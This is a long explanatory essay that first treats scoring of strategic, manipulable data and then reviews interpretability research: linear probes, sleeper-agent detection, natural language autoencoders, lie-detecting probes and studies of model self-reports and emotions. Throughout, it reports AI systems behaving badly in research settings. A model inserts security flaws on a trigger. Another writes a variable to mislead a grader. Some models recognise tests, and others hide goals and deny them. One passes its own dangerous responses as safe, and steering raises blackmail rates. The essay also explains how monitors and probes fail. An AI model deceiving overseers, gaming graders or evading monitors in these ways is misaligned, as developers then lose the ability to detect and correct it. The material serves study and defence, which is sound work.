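Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) considers a partial remedy for receivers that can't commit themselves. An intermediary sees several features of each sender and passes on only a combined score. The receiver still makes the best use of the score, but it can't give more weight to a feature that the intermediary has underweighted. The intermediary can do at least as well as open disclosure, because it could choose to reveal everything. The remedy needs more than one feature, because if the score depended on a single feature, the receiver could undo any reduction in its weight by rescaling the score.

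### When the advice fails

The case for underusing data depends on what the receiver wants to know. A college may value the ability to prepare for a test, since students who prepare well for one exam will probably prepare well for others. When the college puts more weight on scores, they become more informative about this ability but less informative about what students would have scored without special preparation. In the worked example, if gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what the receiver wants to predict, the best weight is higher than the self-consistent one.

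The best weight also depends on the purpose of the test. A firm that judges employees by their output may want them to produce more, whatever this does to its estimates of their talent, and a higher weight encourages them to do so. But a government that decides who is eligible for a benefit would rather people did not spend time and money on meeting its criteria artificially, which gives it an additional reason to reduce the weight.

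When natural action and gaming ability are correlated, the best weight can exceed the naive weight of 1. For example, sellers of poor products may be more willing to buy fake reviews, which narrows the gap between their ratings and those of honest sellers. If the gap narrows moderately and the order of sellers stays mostly intact, the receiver may need a weight above 1 to stretch the differences out again. This weight is still below any positive self-consistent weight, so the receiver is still underusing the data in Frankel and Kartik's sense.

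All of these results are for linear rules, under which each extra unit of $x$ adds the same amount to the score. In slides for a 2020 talk, Frankel and Kartik acknowledged that nonlinear rules can typically do better, but linear ones are simpler and easier to commit to. The model also assumes that the receiver has an accurate idea of how manipulable the data are. In practice, a search engine has to estimate this from the behaviour of people who would prefer to hide it.

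### What resistance to manipulation is worth

In the worked example, ignoring the data gives a loss of 1.00 and using them as well as possible gives 0.289, so the data are worth 0.711. If nobody could manipulate them, they would be worth 1. With a manipulability of 0.1, they are worth 0.99, and underusing them gains almost nothing because even naive trust gives a loss of only 0.01. With a manipulability of 3, the best weight falls to one third and the data are worth 0.444. Naive trust then gives a loss of 9, nine times the loss from ignoring the data.

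A receiver might instead use a measure that senders can't influence but that has random error. In the worked example, such a measure would be as valuable as the manipulable one if its correlation with the natural action were 0.84. With a manipulability of 3, the correlation would only need to be 0.67. These figures favor the manipulable measure because they assume that it would be perfectly accurate if nobody used it and that the receiver can commit to the best weight.

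Receivers often have some data that senders can easily manipulate and some that they can't. Frankel and Kartik suggest that credit scores should put more weight on the length of a borrower's credit history, if it is harder to manipulate, and less on how much of the available credit the borrower is using. A borrower can pay off a card the week before applying for a loan but can't build ten years of credit history that quickly. But the history is useful only if it predicts repayment.

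## How a language model's internal states are read, and whether the readings are cues

Like a lender, the developer of a language model has some evidence that is easy to shape and some that may be harder to shape. Training shapes a model's answers, including its answers about itself, by rewarding some over others. But the developer can also record every number the model computes on the way to an answer, and ordinary training doesn't score those numbers by how they look to an observer. Researchers have found several ways to read them. Whether the readings are cues in the biologists' sense depends on what training shaped the numbers to do.

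### The residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an update from this vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's vector to choose the next token, then repeats the process with the longer text.

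A model's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account by Claude's maker, Anthropic, compares them to neural activity in the brain, which is also hard to decode. Each layer adds to a word's vector of activations instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use what an early layer computed unless another layer cancels it. Halfway through the layers, the vector for the last word of a question may already reflect the question's language, its topic and part of the coming answer.

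A feature such as "this text is in French" tends to correspond to a direction, a particular pattern of increases and decreases across many numbers in a vector, rather than to a single number. The further the vector lies in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the feature.

### From two averages to a probe

A probe estimates one property of a text, or of what the model is doing with it, from the model's activations. The simplest kind needs only averages and a subtraction. Researchers collect some texts that have the property and some that lack it, run them all through the model, and record the activation at the same layer and at the last token of each text. If the average activations of the two groups are $\bar h_{+}$ and $\bar h_{-}$, the probe's direction $d$ and the score $s$ of a new activation $h$ are

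$$d = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}, \qquad s(h) = d \cdot h$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two texts with the property give (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2), and two texts without it give (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average (2, 2). The direction is (3, 0), and the two averages score 15 and 6. A new activation of (5, 7) scores 15, so its text probably has the property. An activation of (1, 9) scores 3, so its text probably doesn't. The second number has no effect on the score because its average is the same in both groups.

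Fitting a probe adjusts the probe's parameters, not the model's. Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the target property scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Models with hidden triggers

The best-known early success of this method involved "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict from the prompt alone whether such a model was about to insert a flaw.

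They fitted their first probe to just two texts. In both, the model was asked whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentioned a year or any code. The researchers then scored the last token of new prompts along the probe's direction, in a middle layer of the model, and the AUROC was 0.993. Probes fitted with similar questions about danger or deception also gave values above 0.99. The method worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, and on some that insulted the user instead of sabotaging code.

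The method is crude, so the researchers ran several controls. On a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training, the direction separated nothing. Random directions did poorly on average, although the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Questions with no clear answer generally made much worse probes. But probes built from a true and a plainly false answer to an unrelated factual question reached up to 0.987.

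So the probe didn't need to capture anything very specific about danger, because the two kinds of prompt differed so much that many directions could detect the difference. About 45% of the way through the layers, the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. For other questions, which the model answered normally in either year, the trigger hardly moved the activations along that direction. This suggests that the activations reflected what the model was going to do and not just the date.

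The researchers warned that this prominence might be an artefact of how they had inserted the trigger. Training had rewarded a different behaviour in each of two situations, which produced a large internal difference as a by-product. The difference might be much smaller in a model that became deceptive in some other way.

Later work has not settled this. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, repeated the method with 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on other hidden triggers in six open models, with AUROCs from about 0.40 to 0.74. However, they took the direction from one model with a trigger and applied it to others, whereas Anthropic had fitted and tested each direction on the same model. Their result shows that a direction transfers poorly, but they did not test whether a freshly fitted one would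 fail. A classifier built on ten features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, transferred somewhat better in most of the models, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.81. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still counts the 2024 probes as a useful application, since a safety filter does not have to explain the danger it flags.

### What a probe may be picking up

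A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most bad cases when the threshold is set to allow few false positives. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified results with an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9% of the transcripts with falsification. For example, if 19% of the bad cases outscored every harmless one and each of the other 81% outscored 97.5% of the harmless ones, the AUROC would be 0.98, but a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless cases would miss that 81%.

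The threshold can also be wrong. A 2025 study reported that a linear probe for deception caught at least 96% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. With the correction, the probe caught 73.2%.

The *AgentDecept* result is also limited because the probe used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it read transcripts produced by a Gemini model. Those activations can reflect only what is in the text, so the probe could not detect anything that Gemini computed but left out of the transcript. Reading a second model's activations may be a good way to analyse text, but it gives no access to the first model's internal states.

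A probe can also learn to detect something that merely accompanies the property in its training examples. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines probes for instructions that attackers plant in web pages or emails to hijack an AI agent. Anthropic runs such probes in many of its products. In the standard test, simple statistics of the conversation, mostly the position of the text, gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using activations, about the same as published probes. When the test included harmless look-alikes, probes trained in the standard way flagged most of them. Such a probe is wrong, like the hawk that misreads a pigeon's limp, but nothing shaped the activations to mislead it.

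### Turning an activation into text

A probe answers only the question that its examples pose, so researchers have to know what they are looking for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that needs no question. It uses two further language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation $h$ and writes a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

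$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the original activation as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, since texts that lead to a smaller error earn a higher reward. The model under study stays fixed throughout.

This formula doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the verbalizer could write gibberish that only the reconstructor could decode. Some early runs degenerated in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for straying too far from its starting style. After training on the summaries, the reconstructions usually accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.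 By the end of all training, the figure was 60% to 80%.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet. After it had read a first line ending in "grab it", but before it wrote any of the second, the explanation of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then edited the explanation to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model switched to rhymes such as "mouse" and "house". The explanation had therefore captured something that influenced what the model wrote next.

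### What the audits found

Anthropic has used these explanations to examine new models before release. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a variable to its code declaring that it had used none. Its written output contained no reasoning about a grader, but the explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that auditors later found similar unwritten reasoning about graders during the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

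The most systematic results are about whether a model recognises that it is being tested, which matters because a model might behave better in a test than in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. More than 5% of responses met this standard in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, no response mentioned a test in writing. In Anthropic's summary, the figure is 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding, 26% for a well-known set of programming problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

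The rule counts a response as aware if even one of its 50 explanations mentions a test, so it is sensitive to occasional errors. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test for no good reason, nearly 5% of responses would count as aware. The same rule flagged very few ordinary conversations, which suggests that such errors are rare. It also flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, but both were about designing evaluations.

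Nobody can directly observe whether a model recognises a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect recognition. The explanations mentioned tests more often when the researchers pushed activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and less often when they pushed the other way. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered the rate of these mentions or left it unchanged. These results support using the rate as a relative measure, but it isn't a reliable count. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 mentioned a test in writing more often than the explanations did, apparently because the 50 tokens taken from a response of several thousand often missed the relevant passage.

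In another experiment, an AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Researchers had trained this version on documents about 52 invented biases of the systems that score AI answers, then taught it to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. With the explanations, but without access to the model's training data, the agent found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the explanations, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations. Success depended on which layer the explanations came from. Those from just before the middle of the model mentioned the scoring systems, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not what connected them.

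### Whom the explanations are for

The explanations contain many false statements. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that when researchers compared them with the text the model had read, claims about general topics were right about 64% of the time and specific quotes or numbers only 24%. Auditors therefore look for themes that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims are more often true. They can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for a claim about the model's reasoning.

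Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, trace the problem to the training objective. A text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one claim at a time in explanations of a Qwen model's activations and found that the reconstruction depended detectably on only about 2% of the specific claims. The test was not very sensitive, so 2% is a lower bound, but the result means that a good reconstruction is weak evidence for any particular detail.

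In small artificial settings, where Dingeto knew exactly what each activation contained, the verbalizer and reconstructor also developed private codes. The verbalizer consistently used false wording that its own reconstructor could interpret but an independently trained one could not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in Claude, because paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction.

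The biological definition helps explain these errors, although neither study uses it. Training changes the explanation because of its effect on the reconstructor, and the reconstructor learns to respond to it. The explanation is therefore a signal to the reconstructor, and a person who reads it is eavesdropping. The two models share a single objective, which rewards explanations that the reconstructor can use, whether or not they are clear to anyone else. The simulated foragers similarly communicated through timing instead of signal strength. An auditor therefore can't assume that the words have their usual meaning, even though training doesn't select the errors for their effect on the auditor.

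Bazzani and Mossing tried to make the explanations more truthful by adding a language-model judge to the training objective, rewarding claims that the judge could verify and penalising those it could show to be false. Using the judge for only the last 50 rounds of training made the explanations substantially more accurate, but using it throughout made them vague and full of hedges. We would expect this of a signal to the judge, because a vague claim is harder to prove false. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead changed the reconstruction objective so that a text must narrow down the whole range of activations it could describe. This curbed the growth of invented claims without a judge.

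More training on the original objective can make explanations less useful in some ways. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their measures of usefulness improved during the first 100 rounds, but some then declined while the reconstructions kept getting better. For instance, explanations became less likely to reveal a plausible method behind a mathematical answer, perhaps because other information was more useful for reconstruction. The method also requires much more computation than a probe, which needs only one multiplication for each number in the activation. Because each activation needs hundreds of tokens of explanation, auditors can't apply the method to every token of a long transcript.

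### FAR.AI's case for reading lies from the inside

The Deception Team at FAR.AI, a research organisation, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that probes could become reliable lie detectors. It mainly criticises the usual alternative, in which a second model monitors the first one's output. The team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having any such goal unless the user supplied a password. When a monitor questioned the model, its denials were convincing, and nothing in them could have exposed the lie. In another demonstration, a model judged the safety of responses accurately, except that it always passed a dangerous response as safe when it recognised the response as its own. A linear probe can't collude in this way because it has no goals.

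The positive argument is that a model that deceives strategically, for example by lying only when it won't get caught or by inventing plausible excuses, probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth. Researchers should then be able to find these representations. The team also expects them to be hard to remove, because suppressing representations that a model uses tends to damage its abilities.

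This argument depends on several conditions, most of which the team states. The model has to represent the deception. A model that had learned to answer "no" by reflex whenever someone asked whether it was misaligned might not do so. The probe has to find the right representation, which a linear probe can't do if the model stores it in a nonlinear form. The probe must also work in situations unlike those in its examples. Finally, training must leave the representation intact. The team notes that typical training puts less pressure on internal features than on outputs, but it doesn't consider the methods ready for use in training.

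Cooney and colleagues tested the third condition by training 13 models to hide something they discussed openly in their private reasoning. One type of model acted on the belief that its user was female. It chose feminine endings when translating the user's sentence into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. Probes that had detected lies well in models instructed to lie did much worse on these models. For one type of probe, the median of the detection rates for lies and for honest answers fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing would give 0.5. For a probe trained on the question "did you lie?", it fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

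Researchers at FAR.AI have since obtained better results from some of the same models (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026, *Telling FIBS*). They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain statements that the model had reason to know were false. Their most complex probe is a small neural network that reads several layers and many tokens at once. In one test, two models denied the same hidden goal in the same words, but only one of them was lying, so no monitor could have told them apart from the text. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, it reached 0.904 to 0.997 on five, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last. The researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's private reasoning, so a model that also concealed its goal there might be harder to catch.

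The most instructive of the eight models had a goal that applied only to business customers. When its instructions described the user as one, the model steered questions about computer hardware towards a fictional company and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. When the instructions described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials that it had the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this role the model may not "believe" that it has the goal. If so, the probe was right in both cases, but a developer who tested the model only as a free customer would have learned nothing about how it treats businesses.

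### Signals between layers

FAR.AI's remark about training pressure is close to the biologists' distinction, but neither FAR.AI nor Anthropic calls activations cues or self-reports signals. Doing so extends a definition made for organisms, with training in place of natural selection. Scott-Phillips's criterion of design allows this fairly easily. Training adjusts a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns inputs into activations, so that its outputs score better. Whether an activation or a self-report is a cue or a signal therefore depends on which effect caused training to keep the change that produced it.

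| What someone reads | The effect that training shaped it for | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary activation | What later layers compute | A signal between layers, a cue for the developer |
| A self-report | How people or other graders score the answer | A signal to them |
| A verbalizer's explanation | How well the reconstructor does | A signal to the reconstructor, on which people eavesdrop |
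| An activation trained on a probe's score | That score | A signal to whoever uses the probe |

Ordinary activations passed between layers meet all three clauses of Maynard Smith and Harper's definition of a signal. An early layer's contribution changes what later layers compute, training kept it because of that effect, and training also shaped how the later layers respond to it. Hormones may be a closer comparison than frog calls, because the sender and receiver are parts of one system.

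A developer with a probe is like the bat that listens to frogs, but is in a better position, because frogs may exaggerate to each other, while training usually discourages a model's layers from passing on misleading information. Training adjusts all the layers to improve a single score, and that score would usually get worse if one layer misinformed a later one. As long as the score doesn't depend on the probe, an activation is a cue for the developer in Scott-Phillips's table.

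Some activations are still more revealing than others. Training a model to deny a goal also changes the activations that produce the denial. These activations are still cues for the developer, because training changed them only to change what the model says, but a probe may detect the trained denial more easily than any goal it conceals. Probes can also become outdated when training doesn't reward concealment. Dingeto found that probes' accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still there, and a new mapping between the old and new activations restored the probes' accuracy. Mosquitoes that use carbon dioxide to find hosts have a similar problem when its background level rises.

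Self-reports are signals because developers usually train a model on scores for its answers after it has learned to predict text. If graders prefer modest, reassuring self-descriptions, the model becomes more likely to produce them, whether or not they are accurate. People respond to self-reports because they have learned that statements generally carry information. Accurate self-reports are signals too. The models that Cooney and colleagues built are an extreme case, since the researchers wrote the denials into the training examples. By contrast, a model that has only learned to predict text describes itself by imitating what people write, and readers' reactions to the description have not shaped it.

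If developers trained a model on a probe's scores of its activations, those activations would become signals to the developer. Dingeto did something similar, adding small readers to a model and training the two together so that certain facts remained easy to extract. In a small language model, newly fitted probes recovered these facts with an AUROC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the extra training. The signal was honest because the training rewarded a match with known facts. Rewarding a model for appearing honest to a lie detector might not produce an honest signal.

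### When the receiver also does the selecting

In the robot experiment, rivals looked for blue light and a separate program decided which robots would reproduce. A developer does both jobs, and this is where the analogy is weakest. Animals that respond to a cue can't choose whether their response affects the next generation of senders. If predators catch the mice that rustle, quieter mice will leave more offspring, no matter how useful the rustling was to the predators. A developer can read activations, refuse to release a model because of them, and still keep the readings out of training. At least in principle, it can commit itself in a way the small bank could not.

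In practice, the separation is hard to keep complete. FAR.AI expects lie detectors to help developers find failures, change their training methods and try again. If developers repeat this until the detector no longer flags the model, they are selecting for models that avoid being flagged, which may be honest or just hard to read. This selection is much weaker than training on the detector's score. Choosing one of ten candidate models conveys at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information about what the developer wants, while training can use the score millions of times.

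A sender's interests are also less clearly defined for a model than for an animal. A frog that attracts females leaves more offspring, and biologists can count them. A model's "interest" here means only what its training rewarded, which may differ from any goals the model has acquired. A model with its own goals might try to influence a reading even if its training had never involved a probe, much as the young chimpanzee faked a cue to keep the banana.

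## Internal readings compared with self-reports

A developer who wants to know whether a model is unsure of an answer, or is hiding a goal, can ask it. Asking takes one sentence and works for any topic the model can discuss, while building a probe requires access to the activations, labelled examples and a decision about what to look for. Internal readings are worth the effort only if they provide information that the model's answers don't, which depends partly on how well models can report on themselves.

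### The case for asking

The main evidence for pain, desires and conscious experience in humans is what people say about themselves. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) cites a survey in which consciousness scientists had more confidence in such reports than in behavioural or neural measures. Perez and Long did not trust the self-reports of the language models of the time, because those reports could come from imitating human writing or from graders who rewarded or penalised claims to have feelings. But they thought training might make self-reports more trustworthy.

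Perez and Long proposed training models on many questions about themselves whose answers researchers already know, such as how likely a model is to answer a given question correctly. Developers would also avoid, as far as possible, training incentives that bias the answers. Perez and Long hoped that models would learn to consult their internal states, and would keep doing so when asked questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether they are in pain. Self-reports would still be signals under this plan, because training would shape them for their effect on graders, but the graders would reward accuracy.

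The weak point is the step from questions with known answers to questions without them, which Perez and Long were not confident would work. They suggested several checks, including whether similar models give similar answers and whether the internal states that cause a report are plausibly related to what it describes. Their case for using self-reports therefore relied partly on internal readings.

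Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider could not learn from its behaviour. They asked models to predict a property of their own reply to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number, without writing the reply first. Before training on this task, the models did about as well as a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. After training on examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

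Binder and colleagues then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model had learned about itself only from these facts, a more capable model should have predicted it at least as well. Yet Llama 3.1 70B had a 17% advantage in accuracy over GPT-4o in predicting Llama's behaviour. When they changed a model's behaviour with further training, it still predicted itself accurately, although this training included no facts about its new behaviour.

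A possible explanation is that the model internally works out its reply and then derives the property from it. Its self-predictions would then show what it is about to do, but not necessarily why. The method also failed on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write. A developer can usually run the model and see what it does, so self-prediction would be most useful in situations that are hard to stage, many of which are complex.

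### Concepts placed in the activations

Researchers can judge whether a model's report about an internal state is right only if they know what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore created the state. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations for a word such as "bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the result to the model's activations while it answered a different prompt. In that prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. A model that mentioned the concept first could have noticed an odd word in its own answer and inferred that a thought had been injected.

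At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no. The successes are therefore hard to explain as guesses or as a general tendency to agree.

The model still failed four times out of five. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When the prompt asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Successful answers also contained details that Lindsey could not verify, such as descriptions of how the thought felt.

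*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces part of the failure to training. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model, some features respond to an injection soon after it happens and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". A version trained only to predict text reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. A second model began to distinguish the two cases when developers trained it to prefer some answers over others.

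Training models to refuse requests seems to have made them less likely to report injections, as it may also teach them to deny having thoughts. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports that removing the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. This suggests that the model often had the information but had learned in training not to report it. The paper also identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an intervention and which position in the text it names.

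Some apparent successes have simpler explanations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which models saw a few texts with labels derived from their own activations and then predicted the labels of new texts. For one type of label, simple classifiers that used only the input matched or outperformed the models. The models could therefore have learned to predict those labels from the texts alone. This objection doesn't apply directly to Lindsey's experiment, where the injection left the text unchanged.

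*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between models' self-reports and readings of their internal activations. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed, then asked the same question in trials without an alteration. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the models' reports distinguished the two conditions no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). Linear probes applied to the same activations detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, where chance is 50%. A third model always gave the same answer, but its stated confidence was lower after an alteration (AUROC 0.647).

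The comparison favours the probes because Ferrara fitted them to labelled examples, while the models had to answer without practice. A model trained to report one kind of alteration correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even though the test pushed its activations in directions absent from its training. Asking a model can therefore work as well as reading its internal state, at least for a kind of alteration that developers have trained it to report. The untrained models were also smaller than Gemma 3 27B and probably much smaller than Claude Opus 4.1, which may be why they did worse.

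### Ratings of happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity

An injected concept is unlike anything that happens in normal use. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) instead studied states that arise during a conversation. Developers already ask models to rate such states numerically, for example in Anthropic's model welfare assessments, and the paper investigates what those ratings measure.

The researchers used eight models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played a user discussing a topic such as moving to a new city or getting another rejection. After every turn, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy it was. They asked separately how interested, focused and impulsive it was. They left each question and its answer out of the conversation so that one rating could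 not influence the next.

For each of the four concepts, they also fitted a probe to the difference between a model's activations under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad. They checked the probes in two ways. First, they steered the model by pushing its activations along the probe's direction as it wrote. Another model then compared pairs of responses steered in opposite directions and picked the intended one 63% to 97% of the time. Second, they told the models to respond in the happiest or saddest way possible, and did the same for the other concepts. The probe scores differed in the right direction for all 32 combinations of model and concept, and significantly for 31.

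Martorell and Bianchi then compared the ratings with two probe readings. They took one over the model's previous response, before the question, and the other at the start of the model's answer.

| | Probe before the question | Probe after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with a significant positive link to the rating, out of 32 | 13 | 19 |
| Variance in the rating explained by the probe in those combinations | 2.0% | 13.6% |
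| Variance explained across all 32 combinations | 1.0% | 8.4% |

Explaining 2.0% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14, and 13.6% to about 0.37. On average, the models also rated themselves as happier, more interested and more focused over the ten turns, while the earlier probe scores for all three fell.

Asking the rating question changed the probe score. The score at the start of the model's answer differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from the score at the start of its next answer in the undisturbed conversation. A question about the length of the previous response had just as large an effect, so the change wasn't a reaction to being asked about feelings. All the questions required a single-digit answer, which may be enough to put a model in a very different state from when it is giving advice about moving house.

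Another reason the reading after the question is hard to interpret is that the activations at that point also produce the rating. The probe may therefore partly detect the number the model is about to give, as Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge. This makes the 13.6% weak evidence that the rating measures a state separate from the answer.

Steering provides better evidence that models use these directions. When the researchers steered a model along a probe's direction during the conversation and the question, the rating moved as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. The average difference between steering one way and the other was 2.1 points for happiness and 0.9 to 1.0 for the other concepts. Pushing activations in any direction might disturb a rating, so they also tried 20 random directions in each of two small LLaMA models. The probe's direction had a larger effect than all the random directions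 in only four of eight cases.

They then varied when they steered one of these models. Steering only during the previous response moved the probe score for that response by 9 to 16 times its normal standard deviation, yet barely changed the rating. Steering from the question onwards had 68% to 104% of the full effect. The rating depended mostly on the model's state while answering, although the model could in principle have used its earlier state. Asking models how they had felt while writing the last response helped only slightly.

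A happiness rating should also be more closely linked to the happiness probe than to the other three. A rating was most closely linked to its own probe in nine of the 32 combinations, and chance would give eight. A more sensitive test found that ratings were linked slightly more closely to their own probes. But in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the happiness rating was far more closely linked to the interest probe than to the happiness probe. The models' self-ratings were also almost as closely related to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant", which is another name for themselves.

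Within the LLaMA and Gemma families, larger models' ratings were no more closely linked to the earlier state and matched their own probes no better, although larger models did distinguish more clearly between themselves and the user. The largest model had only 27 billion parameters, the researchers used one wording for each concept, and the models could not reason before answering. The results may therefore not hold for the most capable models, but developers would have to show that their models' ratings track the model's state before the question was asked.

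A developer can read a probe during an ordinary conversation without asking the model anything, but loses this advantage if the reading is taken while the model answers a question about itself. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests, reports that emotion probes on Claude Mythos 5 showed more joy and less fear when the question came with an introduction from the company's welfare team. Models also have some control over their activations. In Lindsey's experiments, models writing a sentence represented an unrelated word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to.

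Newer models' self-reports often include warnings not to trust them. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model of that name described its self-reports as unreliable 97% of the time, and 74% of the time said that it may be answering positively only because of its training. These warnings are also self-reports, and training may have produced them as easily as it produced the positive answers, so they don't show that the model has examined itself. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* similarly argues that an earlier Claude model answered welfare questions as if it had learned in training how to answer them.

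### Emotions or situations

Martorell and Bianchi judged the ratings against the probes, but researchers choose a probe's name, and the name may be wrong. In an example from *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a search for emotions in a Llama model found internal features that seemed to represent boredom, excitement and confusion. But they represented scenes in which people might have those emotions. The "boredom" feature made words such as "wait" more likely, the "excitement" feature "festival" and "concert", and the "confusion" feature "street" and "sidewalk".

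A larger dispute concerns a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, deriving each from stories about characters with that emotion. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes a steering experiment in which pushing the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%, while pushing it the other way reduced the rate to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the model has "functional emotions", which influence its behaviour much as emotions influence people's, but they did not claim that it feels anything.

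The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross accept that the directions affect what Claude writes, but think they probably represent the concepts of emotions rather than the emotions themselves. Reading the word "fear" activates the concept without making the reader afraid. They point out that fear in humans narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, whereas Anthropic measured only changes in what the model wrote and chose. They also argue that an emotion has no consistent pattern of activity in the human brain, while Claude's directions are consistent. This argument is less convincing, because some of the human variation is between individuals, and every copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the same weights.

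*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise describes the results as evidence of emotion concepts, not complete emotions. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* is more favourable. It notes that the same "desperate" pattern led to different behaviour in different situations, as an emotion might, and suggests that something like emotions can exist without feelings.

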